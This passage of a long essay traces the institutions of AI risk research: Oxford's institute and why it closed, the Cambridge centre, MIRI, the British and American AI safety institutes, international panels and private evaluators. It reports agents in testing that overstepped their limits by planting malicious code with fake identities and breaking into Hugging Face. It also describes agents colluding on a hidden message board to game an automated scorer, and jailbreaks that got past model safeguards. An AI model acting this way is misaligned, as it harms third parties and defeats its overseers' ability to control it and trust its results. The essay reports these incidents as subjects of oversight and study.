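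The statement's effect on governments is easy to overstate. Six days before it appeared, the office of Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had already listed existential threats among the risks he had discussed with the heads of the same three companies. Sunak responded publicly to the statement by saying that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. The statement may have made it easier for him to act, and Britain set up its own AI safety body that year.

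### Why Oxford closed its institute

By the time of the 2023 statement, the institute that had done most to make the subject respectable could no longer hire freely, though not for lack of money. By Sandberg's figures, it received about £4.4 million in the years up to 2016. Martin's school gave almost 60% of that, and the rest was split fairly evenly between the insurance company Amlin and private donors. Open Philanthropy then gave more than three times as much in two grants, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and a large part of it remained unspent.

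The money remained unspent because the faculty controlled hiring. At its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff and had added a two-year programme for young researchers and a team on AI governance. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's recruitment and fundraising, though the two sides occasionally negotiated exceptions. The AI governance team left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation. By June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024.

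Sandberg calls this a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The institute worked quickly and flexibly, while the faculty had rigid rules. One administrator counted 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project at the institute, was offered money to predict the second wave worldwide, but the university could not easily accept a grant that would pay outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

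In a later chapter called "Learnings", Sandberg is more critical of the institute itself. He writes that it "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to form a stable relationship with the faculty. He admits that members several times misjudged how people elsewhere in the university would take their messages, and he advises others to find friendly translators and bridge-builders. He also thinks the institute kept its informal habits for too long as it grew. It held very few planning meetings and deliberately played down credentials and organisational politics. This chapter deserves more weight than the complaint about bureaucracy, because Sandberg loved the institute and had little reason to invent faults in it.

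Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, writing that in his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived in 2011, colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything. Ó hÉigeartaigh met him once a month and found that nearly everything the institute wanted was possible if it followed the right procedure or told the right person. The same administrator later worked over an Easter holiday to sort out a visa for a researcher's wife. Ó hÉigeartaigh went on to run the Cambridge centre and may be comparing Oxford with his own way of doing things. He also accepts that by the end relations may have been too bad for monthly meetings to help.

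Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* gives an example of the small things that annoyed the faculty. The institute bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty ended up paying the monthly charges. Those charges alone would not have been a reason to close the institute. But the faculty was the legal home of staff whose research it hadn't chosen and whose donors it didn't answer to, and it would have to deal with anything that went wrong.

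A deeper explanation is that the two sides valued different work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that philosophers wanted well-cited papers in prestigious journals, but at the institute, he said, "The currency was cool ideas that could improve the world." In the early years, the researchers had to write for both audiences because they were short of money. Open Philanthropy's grants removed that need, and the faculty then had much less reason to be pleased with the researchers.

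Several accounts discuss Bostrom's leadership. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thinks it set the institute back by about a year. At some point the institute also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received.

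### Did the scandals matter?

Many people outside Oxford assumed that scandal had closed the institute. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email to an online discussion group, in which he had used a racial slur and written that black people were less intelligent than white people. A critic had found the email and was about to release it. Some of Bostrom's own staff thought the apology insensitive. The university suspended him and barred him from contact with his colleagues while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

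The freeze began more than two years before the email came to light, so the email can't explain it. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had influenced the closure and was told that it had not, and that the reason given was a lack of capacity to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted him. In its public statement, it said only that "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research". The affair may still have mattered at the end, because for months the director could not speak to his staff while they were looking for a new home for the institute in the physics faculty, in one of the colleges or outside the university.

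In late 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed in a fraud. By then the institute shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and some of its staff had travelled to the Bahamas that summer to discuss his plans for giving. The collapse also came after the freeze. The Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, was at least as close to effective altruism and employed one of the movement's founders, yet it was still open when Bostrom's institute shut. Ough describes the Global Priorities Institute as less zany and more academically legible. The comparison is evidence that hostility to the movement or its donors was not the main cause of the closure.

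The faculty's own reasons are largely unknown, because its chair declined to speak to Ough and nearly everything on record comes from the institute's side. The available evidence suggests that the faculty lost patience with an institute that had grown while neglecting their relationship, and that the scandals came too late to do more than weaken the institute's chances of rescue. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020. Staff had been reluctant to leave because they valued the Oxford name, which had helped greatly to get their subject out of the reputational trap.

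### How Cambridge kept its centre

The Cambridge centre is still open. In November 2023, while Oxford was preparing to let its institute's contracts lapse, the Cambridge centre became one of three founding centres of a new Institute for Technology and Humanity (CSER, *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge*, 2023). The political scientist S.M. Amadae has directed the Cambridge centre since March 2025. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* (May 2026), she introduced a free textbook and online course on nuclear weapons and warned of a new arms race.

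CSER still can't take its future for granted. The historian Matthew Connelly became director in July 2023 in a five-year post, but left for Columbia University after about eighteen months. The advertisement for his successor, CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), offered a single year in the first instance, which Amadae has already outlasted. Making the job permanent would depend on the success of a new master's degree in global risk and resilience, and the director's duties included helping to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

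| | Oxford institute | Cambridge centre |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Its founder throughout | Several directors in turn |
| Oversight | Faculty of Philosophy | Management committee of senior academics, within a larger institute since 2023 |
| Main private money | James Martin, Amlin, later Open Philanthropy | Jaan Tallinn, Future of Life Institute, individual donors |
| Teaching | No duty to teach | Master's degree |
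| Fundraising | Frozen by the faculty from 2020 | Promoted by the university |
| Status in 2026 | Closed in April 2024 | Open, long-term future unsettled |

Rees is the most obvious difference. His standing certainly attracted money. *Carl Feinberg*, a profile of one of the centre's donors, traces Feinberg's interest to his deep respect for Rees. Rees's standing probably also helped attract colleagues such as the economist Partha Dasgupta, who chaired the management committee. It is harder to judge how much it would help in a serious quarrel with the university, since the centre seems never to have had one on the scale of Oxford's. Bostrom was also famous by 2015, but mainly outside his faculty, while Rees had spent decades working with the people who run Cambridge.

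Funding alone explains little about why one institute closed and the other survived, since the one that closed had more money. Both depended on a handful of wealthy people. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), a notice of a $1 million grant, states that the centre could not have recruited Connelly without its support. The main difference was in how the universities handled donors. Oxford stopped its institute from raising money, while Cambridge's fundraising office invites gifts to the centre on its website.

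Governance seems to best explain why the Cambridge centre lasted. A committee of senior Cambridge professors shared responsibility for the centre and could explain it to others. The centre could also continue when a director left. Its master's degree gives the university something it values and gives the centre students who may go into research or government. In Guston's terms, the degree is a boundary object. Oxford's researchers made nothing similar for their faculty once they no longer needed its approval for their papers. Rees's standing probably helped by making it easy to recruit the committee.

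This is only the most likely interpretation, since there are just two institutes to compare, and they were in different universities and under different faculties. The arrangement also had drawbacks. Ó hÉigeartaigh has said that most of the senior board were not involved in the field and saw things quite differently from him, and that he was too junior to impose his own strategy. He considered resigning in 2015. Bostrom could move his whole institute to AI when he thought AI mattered most, years before it was fashionable, whereas a committee might have told him to wait.

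The Oxford institute had several funders, and Open Philanthropy supported it generously to the end. But only the faculty could issue employment contracts, and its refusal to do so did as much damage as a donor could have done by withdrawing a grant. The institute had the same weakness as the IPCC, in that its willing backers could not keep it going once another backer refused.

### Cremer and Kemp's critique

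The two institutes also produced sharp critics of the field. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at the Oxford institute, and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre published *Democratising Risk*. They criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which combines the hope of transforming humanity through technology with the belief that the far future matters more than anything else. They argued that Bostrom's definition of existential risk takes this view for granted because it refers to lost potential. People who disagree about whether humanity ought to settle the galaxy will also disagree about what counts as lost potential.

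Cremer and Kemp therefore criticised the field's methods. Researchers tended to list hazards such as AI, pandemics and asteroids and ask how likely each was to wipe out humanity. Cremer and Kemp wanted more attention to what makes societies vulnerable and how dangers combine. Cremer told Ough that much of the Oxford institute's research was poor and perhaps even harmful, and that researchers should study the actors and institutions that raise overall risk. For example, a researcher working from a list of hazards might propose better protective equipment for the next pandemic without examining the factory farms where new viruses can emerge.

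Their last argument was that a few donors who shared the techno-utopian outlook paid for much of the field, so researchers had reason not to offend them. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators in arguments over whether to publish, partly because some feared for their own funding or their institutions'. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to spread its funding more widely and to let ordinary citizens help decide which risks humanity should run.

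According to Ough, the Oxford side usually replies that studying root causes is worthwhile but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small institution. Leaving that work to others is reasonable if somebody else is doing it. Seth Baum, who runs a separate institute on global catastrophic risk, offers a partial defence. He thinks Bostrom and his colleagues backed up their public prominence with significant research, unlike some famous scientists who have written about the end of civilisation.

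The proposal for more democracy is better suited to settling questions of value than questions of fact. Citizens are entitled to decide how much risk they will accept for faster progress, but a vote can't establish how likely an AI system is to escape control. More democracy might not move attention away from AI either, since a large majority in Verasight's poll supported outside review, which suggests that fear of AI isn't limited to a few rich men.

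Cremer and Kemp were right that funding is concentrated among a few donors. Tallinn helped to found both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, which later paid for the centre's director, and he has also given to MIRI. It is harder to show that this concentration distorted the research. The Future of Life Institute is best known for its work on AI, yet in its grant notice it praised the centre's papers on volcanic eruptions and catastrophic climate change, and Kemp was the lead author of the climate paper. This is only mild reassurance, because a donor who tolerates work on other risks might still object to a paper that attacked donors. In the one closure so far, the threat came from the university, and the main donor was still willing to pay.

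### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI was unusually free to change course because it did not answer to a university faculty and had received large donations. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave it about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-created Ethereum, gave more than $4 million. Its leaders had already admitted that their main line of technical research had not worked out, and in January 2024 they announced that they no longer expected such research to succeed in time. They would prioritize public communication and policy, aiming to persuade the major powers to stop the development of the most advanced AI everywhere.

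In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. They argue that companies train AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can be sure what goals a system will end up with. They say a system far more capable than people, with goals even slightly different from theirs, would use the world's resources for its own goals, and people would die as a side effect. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, objected that the case depends too much on a sudden leap in ability that would leave no time to learn from weaker systems.

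The book did not rely on its authors' reputations. It carried praise from Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, whose standing comes from outside computer science. MIRI also set up a team to work out how countries could verify a halt, and in November 2025 it published a draft international agreement. A diplomat who thinks the authors are far too gloomy could still use parts of the draft, such as its rules for monitoring large collections of AI chips.

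MIRI has outlived the far more respectable institute at Oxford, mainly through argument and publicity. This is some evidence against the prediction that outsiders need borrowed standing and useful products to last. However, much of MIRI's influence reached governments through people who did have standing, and a bestseller doesn't by itself show that any official has changed a decision. MIRI's freedom also depends on its savings. In December 2025 it held its first public fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million, and a fund that mostly distributes Tallinn's money offered to match part of it.

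## What happened when governments set up their own AI safety institutes?

In 2023 governments began hiring people who had spent years at charities and university institutes warning about AI. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute that November, and the United States announced one the same week. Each institute is part of a government department, so both count as insider-led, although many of their experts came from groups that had no access to ministers a few years earlier. The two institutes started together and did similar work, but their governments later treated them very differently. Comparing them is therefore a fairly direct test of the prediction that depending on one political principal endangers a body, whether insiders or outsiders lead it.

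### Hiring the people who had raised the alarm

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. Its chairman, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had just published an essay calling for a slower race to build superhuman AI. By his account, the department had only one researcher working full-time on the most advanced models when he arrived. The taskforce made up for this by working with outside groups, including the Center for AI Safety and the evaluator now called METR.

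Several senior technical staff had worked on AI risk or at AI companies. Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer, had helped run the AI governance team at Bostrom's Oxford institute and then worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who led its research, came from Google DeepMind and had also worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety in Washington, had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI and later founded the research group that METR grew out of.

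The first directors were government insiders. Ollie Ilott had worked in the British prime minister's office, and his American counterpart had advised President Biden on economic policy. Each institute therefore combined a director who knew how to get decisions from a ministry with technical staff who knew the models. This mix of people from government and science fits Guston's idea of a boundary organization, but the institutes answered only to their governments, and no scientific body had similar power to hold them to account.

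### How the institutes test a model

Before releasing a new model, a company that agrees to a test gives the institute access to it, sometimes in a version with fewer safeguards. The testers set the model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and record how far it gets. They also try to trick it into giving dangerous help it is supposed to refuse. They report weaknesses to the company, which can fix them before release. There is no pass mark, and the company decides what to do about the results.

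The British institute publishes Inspect, the software it uses for these tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. They also credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, citing the annual report of the ministry that runs it. The spread of Inspect is better evidence of the institute's credibility, because American evaluators use the software voluntarily, while the ministry has an interest in praising its own institute.

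The institutes also do research that doesn't depend on early access. Staff at the British institute and their colleagues measured how well 19 language models could change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people, and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Publishing in a leading journal gives the institute some standing with scientists who have no reason to trust a ministry.

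According to the AI Security Institute, closed models lead openly published ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model therefore has perhaps half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

The American institute was also supposed to help write standards. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency known mostly for precise measurement. NIST's standards are usually voluntary, and companies adopt them because customers or regulators ask for them.

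Testing AI agents can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The testers had deliberately given the agent internet access and were not actively watching it. The institute's own staff discovered the incident, published an account of it and set out to change their methods.

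That disclosure adds more to the institute's credibility than praise from ministers does. It is also the kind of evidence needed for Charles Powers's test of a boundary organization, because an institute concerned mainly with its own survival would have had good reason to keep the incident quiet.

### Seventeen days without access

The British institute cannot force a company to hand over a model, delay a release or repair a safeguard. Ministers in the Labour government elected in 2024 said they would put it on a statutory footing, but it is still a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Until Parliament passes an act to change that, the institute depends on the goodwill of companies that are mostly American.

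In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, summarises the reports by Politico and Bloomberg. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and explained the policy by saying "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

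Politico published its report on 24 September, two days after President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations. The White House dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing an article in the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the two reports.

The interruption was short, but it showed that companies under the same government can all withdraw from working with the institute at once, whether or not they want to. The institute's agreements with several competing companies seem to protect it from a quarrel with any one of them, but that support is worth much less if one official can end it.

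Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it develop ways to verify what AI developers are doing, trace the actions of AI agents, and help other British testers become trusted suppliers. They think it could be an honest broker because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. These are sensible uses of its staff, and the persuasion study shows that it can do useful work on models that are already public. But none of this replaces testing a model before release, when the company can still fix a fault before it reaches the public.

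### How independent is the British institute?

Wählisch thinks voluntary access makes the institute weaker than its reputation suggests. If it criticises a company too strongly, the company may stop cooperating. The company can also say in its own report that a government institute tested its model, without revealing what the institute found or whether it was satisfied with the fixes.

The early record gives this worry some support. In May 2024 the institute published test results for five models but identified them only by colour, so readers could not tell which company had done badly. Later that year it published a joint report with the American institute on a named model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers found that publicly known tricks got past the model's safeguards in most cases, and Anthropic continued to work with both institutes. One case is not enough to show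 how much criticism a company will accept, and outsiders do not know what the testers have chosen not to publish.

The institute is also close to politicians. Until September 2026, Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she was leaving both full-time posts for personal reasons and would become vice-chair. In it, the AI minister thanked her for establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government wants companies to build data centres. So the person in charge of testing companies' models had also helped to attract AI investment. There is no sign that this changed any test result, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it had.

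Ministers have also changed the institute's purpose. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its official remit but left most of its existing work on dangerous capabilities intact, so researchers who studied discrimination by AI systems had more reason to object than those who studied bioweapons.

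The best evidence so far of the AI Security Institute's influence is a letter its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) says that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it calls this highly uncertain. The institute and the prime minister's office both published the letter the next day, and Burnham cited it that day when he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He said he wanted the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a compact on AI when Britain hosts its summit in 2027.

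The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter, in which the directors wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". They added that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This is blunt for a government unit that needs the companies' cooperation. But the prime minister appears to have welcomed the letter, so it does not show that the institute would tell him something he did not want to hear.

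The letter probably didn't cause Burnham's interest in the subject either, since he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before it was dated. He may even have asked for the letter. But unlike Chris Wright, who picked the people who wrote his climate report, Burnham inherited an institute that had been testing models for more than two and a half years, so he could not have created it to get this answer. If the G20 compact includes the independent verification Burnham wants, drafts and officials' testimony might show how much of it came from the institute.

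### The American institute under two presidents

The Biden administration announced the American institute in November 2023, two days after the president signed an executive order on AI. Congress had not passed a law to create it, but gave it $10 million in its first full year. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the institute examine major models before and after release. By the end of the year it had published the results of two tests it ran with its British counterpart.

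Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the institute's director left a few weeks later. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. Wählisch cites this as an example of how quickly a new government can redirect an institute.

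The centre continued its work, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that they performed worse than leading American models and were easier to misuse. The finding may well have been correct, but it suited an administration that wanted to compete with China, so it could not show whether the centre was free to publish unwelcome results.

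In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher, to direct the centre and removed him within days. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the Washington Post's sources said that officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months without giving a public reason. His departure left the centre without permanent leadership (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

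Burns and Fall had almost opposite backgrounds. Burns knew the technology and had worked for one of the companies that the centre tests, while Fall was a science administrator who had already served under the same president. Neither lasted long, which suggests that a leader's background did not determine how long they stayed. Burns's case does show that someone can lose official access because of an industry tie, even though the British and American institutes had both built their technical teams from people with such ties.

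The centre also had little part in the government's most drastic action on AI that year. In June the Commerce Department's use of export controls effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from the market. Lutnick lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, saying he was satisfied with the company's security plans. In July the White House started a programme to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities. According to InternetUA, the programme named several federal bodies as participants but left out the centre, although cybersecurity was one of the centre's main subjects.

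Over the summer the centre stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress asked why. CAISI then got a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

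Two former officials said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press article from November (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. The head of NIST was the centre's acting director at the time.

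| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No law of its own | No law of its own |
| Place in government | Directorate of the science ministry | Part of NIST in the Commerce Department, with reported informal links to the White House |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Access to models | Voluntary, interrupted in September 2026 | Voluntary |
| Publication | Continues, including an account of its own failure | Reports stopped by August 2026 |
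| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | Acting director with another full-time job |

The British budget in the table is calculated from the Associated Press's report that the American centre gets about one-eighth as much. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, the American centre's $10 million would pay for about 33 people. That is very few for a country whose companies release several major models a year, and some of those people will need to work on standards.

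### Would it help to be closer to the president?

Critics of the arrangement with the White House fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that bringing the centre closer to Trump could give it more prominence, and perhaps more money. Their argument is serious because a small unit several levels below a cabinet secretary is easy to overlook, as the events of June and July suggest. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

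Britain's experience partly supports it. The British institute has always had close links to the prime minister's office, and has about eight times the money. Leung advised the prime minister while running the institute's technical work. In August 2026 Ilott, its first director, became head of a new AI Taskforce in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The institute has published its work throughout, so closeness to a head of government does not by itself stop a research body from publishing.

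But the British links are public. The government announced Leung's and Ilott's appointments, so a member of Parliament can ask what they do. An informal instruction to report to a White House office leaves Congress much less to examine. The American centre had also stopped publishing before the new arrangement came to light. If it gets more money and starts publishing again, including results that embarrass an American company, the optimists were right. If it gets more money but doesn't publish, it would be useful to the president, but outside scientists would have nothing to check.

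### Does dependence on one government explain the difference?

The American case fits the prediction well. One government created the centre, funded it and set its mandate. When that government's priorities changed, the centre lost its original mission, then two directors, and then its public reports. Several AI companies wanted it to survive but could not fund it without ruining its independence. Congress controls the budget and could have acted as a second principal. It asked questions in August, but the reports had not returned by November.

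The British institute is almost as dependent on one government, and it has done much better. It survived a change of governing party in 2024 and has worked under three prime ministers, Sunak, Keir Starmer and Burnham, all of whom wanted it. Its success therefore doesn't contradict the prediction, which concerns what happens when a principal turns hostile or loses interest.

There are other explanations for the difference. The American institute began under an executive order that Trump had promised to revoke, so it was associated with his opponent from the start. Conservatives founded the British institute, and the Labour party that inherited it had no objection to it. The British institute was also larger, with enough staff to cope with the loss of a director. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these factors mattered.

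A statute might help, but the decline of the US biosecurity board suggests it would probably help less than its supporters hope. A legal right to test models would help the British institute more than a guarantee of its existence, though the law might not bind a company that kept a new model out of Britain. A legal right to publish would also help, because a minister who wanted to stop a report would have to break the law or change it.

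### A network with different ideas of safety

Other governments copied the idea quickly. Wählisch lists comparable bodies in Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union. An international network of institutes, whose ten founding members included Britain and the United States, held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The members wanted to compare methods, run joint tests and avoid making companies repeat the same work for every country.

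Some members of the network have laboratories, while others mainly coordinate researchers elsewhere. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science. The change made it easier for governments to take part without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Governments with different aims can work together on testing methods, since a country that fears catastrophe and a country that wants exports both need to know whether a test is accurate.

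Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute but is still debating its purpose. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants a narrow research body that studies threats from the most advanced models to national security and technological sovereignty, with no regulatory role. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to also cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in fields such as employment and health care. Wählisch is more concerned with what happens after a test, and wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand a correction and when the public should learn of a danger.

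The network does not solve the problem of dependence, because it has no power over companies and one member's access to a model does not extend to the others. When the White House restricted British access in September, the network could not provide a substitute.

### Two attempts at an IPCC for AI

Governments have also tried to create something closer to the IPCC, which assesses published research instead of testing anything. The first attempt was the International AI Safety Report. Countries at the British AI summit of November 2023 backed the idea, and the British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. About 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Around 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026.

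The nominees comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report says. Unlike an IPCC summary, it does not need line-by-line approval from governments, so it can be produced much faster. Speed matters because an assessment of AI would go out of date several times during one IPCC cycle. Bengio's team produced an interim version within about six months and has issued short updates between editions.

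In some ways the arrangement resembles the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which was made up of eminent scientists and had little government involvement. Bengio's report has had the money, the staff and the panel chosen by governments that the group lacked. But most of the money and staff come from Britain, and the report's secretariat is in the AI Security Institute, so a British government that lost interest in the institute could also damage the report.

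The United States declined to endorse the second edition, but this did not stop the work or its publication. In the IPCC, an American objection could have held up the summary for days or changed its wording. The second edition did lose political weight, because American officials had no part in approving its conclusions and can easily treat them as somebody else's opinion.

The second attempt is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The secretary-general proposes its 40 members after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two can have the same nationality or affiliation. The panel writes an annual report and presents it to a UN meeting on AI governance. The report is supposed to be relevant to policy without recommending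 any, and its text does not need governments' approval.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Scientific leaders elected by governments, mostly from nominations | The chair chooses writers, governments nominate advisers | Secretary-general proposes, General Assembly appoints |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for summaries | Chair and writers | Panel members |
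| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | About one year | One year |

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. That objection was to the UN's role, not to any scientific claim, which fits the prediction that disputes in a body serving many governments will be about who takes part and who decides. The majority vote also mattered, because under the IPCC's consensus rule the United States might have blocked the appointments.

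Both reports are less vulnerable to a veto than the IPCC's, but unlike climate science, they depend on companies for much of their evidence. They can assess only what companies and testing institutes publish, so they lose evidence when an institute stops publishing. Their writers may have the confidence of most of the world's governments and still know less about the newest models than a mid-level engineer at an AI company.

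## Can private AI evaluators be independent?

A few private evaluators see more of unreleased AI models than almost anyone else outside the companies that build them. The best known is METR, an American non-profit that tests AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Another is Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model will deceive the people it works for. Neither has a legal right to examine anything, so each sees only what a company agrees to show it.

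Apollo Research's *Scheming research* gives a typical example. In July 2026 Apollo assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with the company's other recent models. The findings are part of the model's system card, the document a company publishes about a new model, so OpenAI published the findings about its own model. Apollo has called for outsiders to assess training runs too, which would require even more cooperation from developers.

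### Money from donors, models from companies

METR started in 2022 as a team inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. METR was outsider-led but has since gained some official access. It has a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute, which also helps fund it. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about incidents involving AI agents.

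METR's clearest influence so far has been on company policy. In September 2023 it promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a developer promises stronger safeguards once tests show that its models have become more dangerous. By February 2025, according to METR's *Updates*, eight companies had published safety policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Companies can use these policies to reassure customers, and researchers can use them to check whether companies keep their promises. This fits the prediction that outsiders who last will make things both sides can use. However, the companies write the policies themselves and can change them.

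METR is funded by donations from foundations, pooled funds and individuals. It has taken no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, roughly seven times the yearly budget of the US government's AI testing centre, though the commitments may cover several years. METR has so many donors that it could probably survive the loss of one, although a list of donors does not show how much each gives.

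The companies do give METR free use of their models, which can be worth a lot. They are also its main rivals for staff. Barnes explains that METR has to follow the latest safety research closely, and so hires people who might otherwise work for the companies it assesses.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought METR into its investigation of the agents' behaviour, under an agreement the two reached on 29 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

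They found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on their test.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. Six resembled questions from a plan for such investigations that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out three topics from METR's plan: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for fixing them. An outsider who read only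 the word "independent" in the title might assume they had looked at all of this.

OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises. They wrote in their drafts that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. It eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke with nine of its researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

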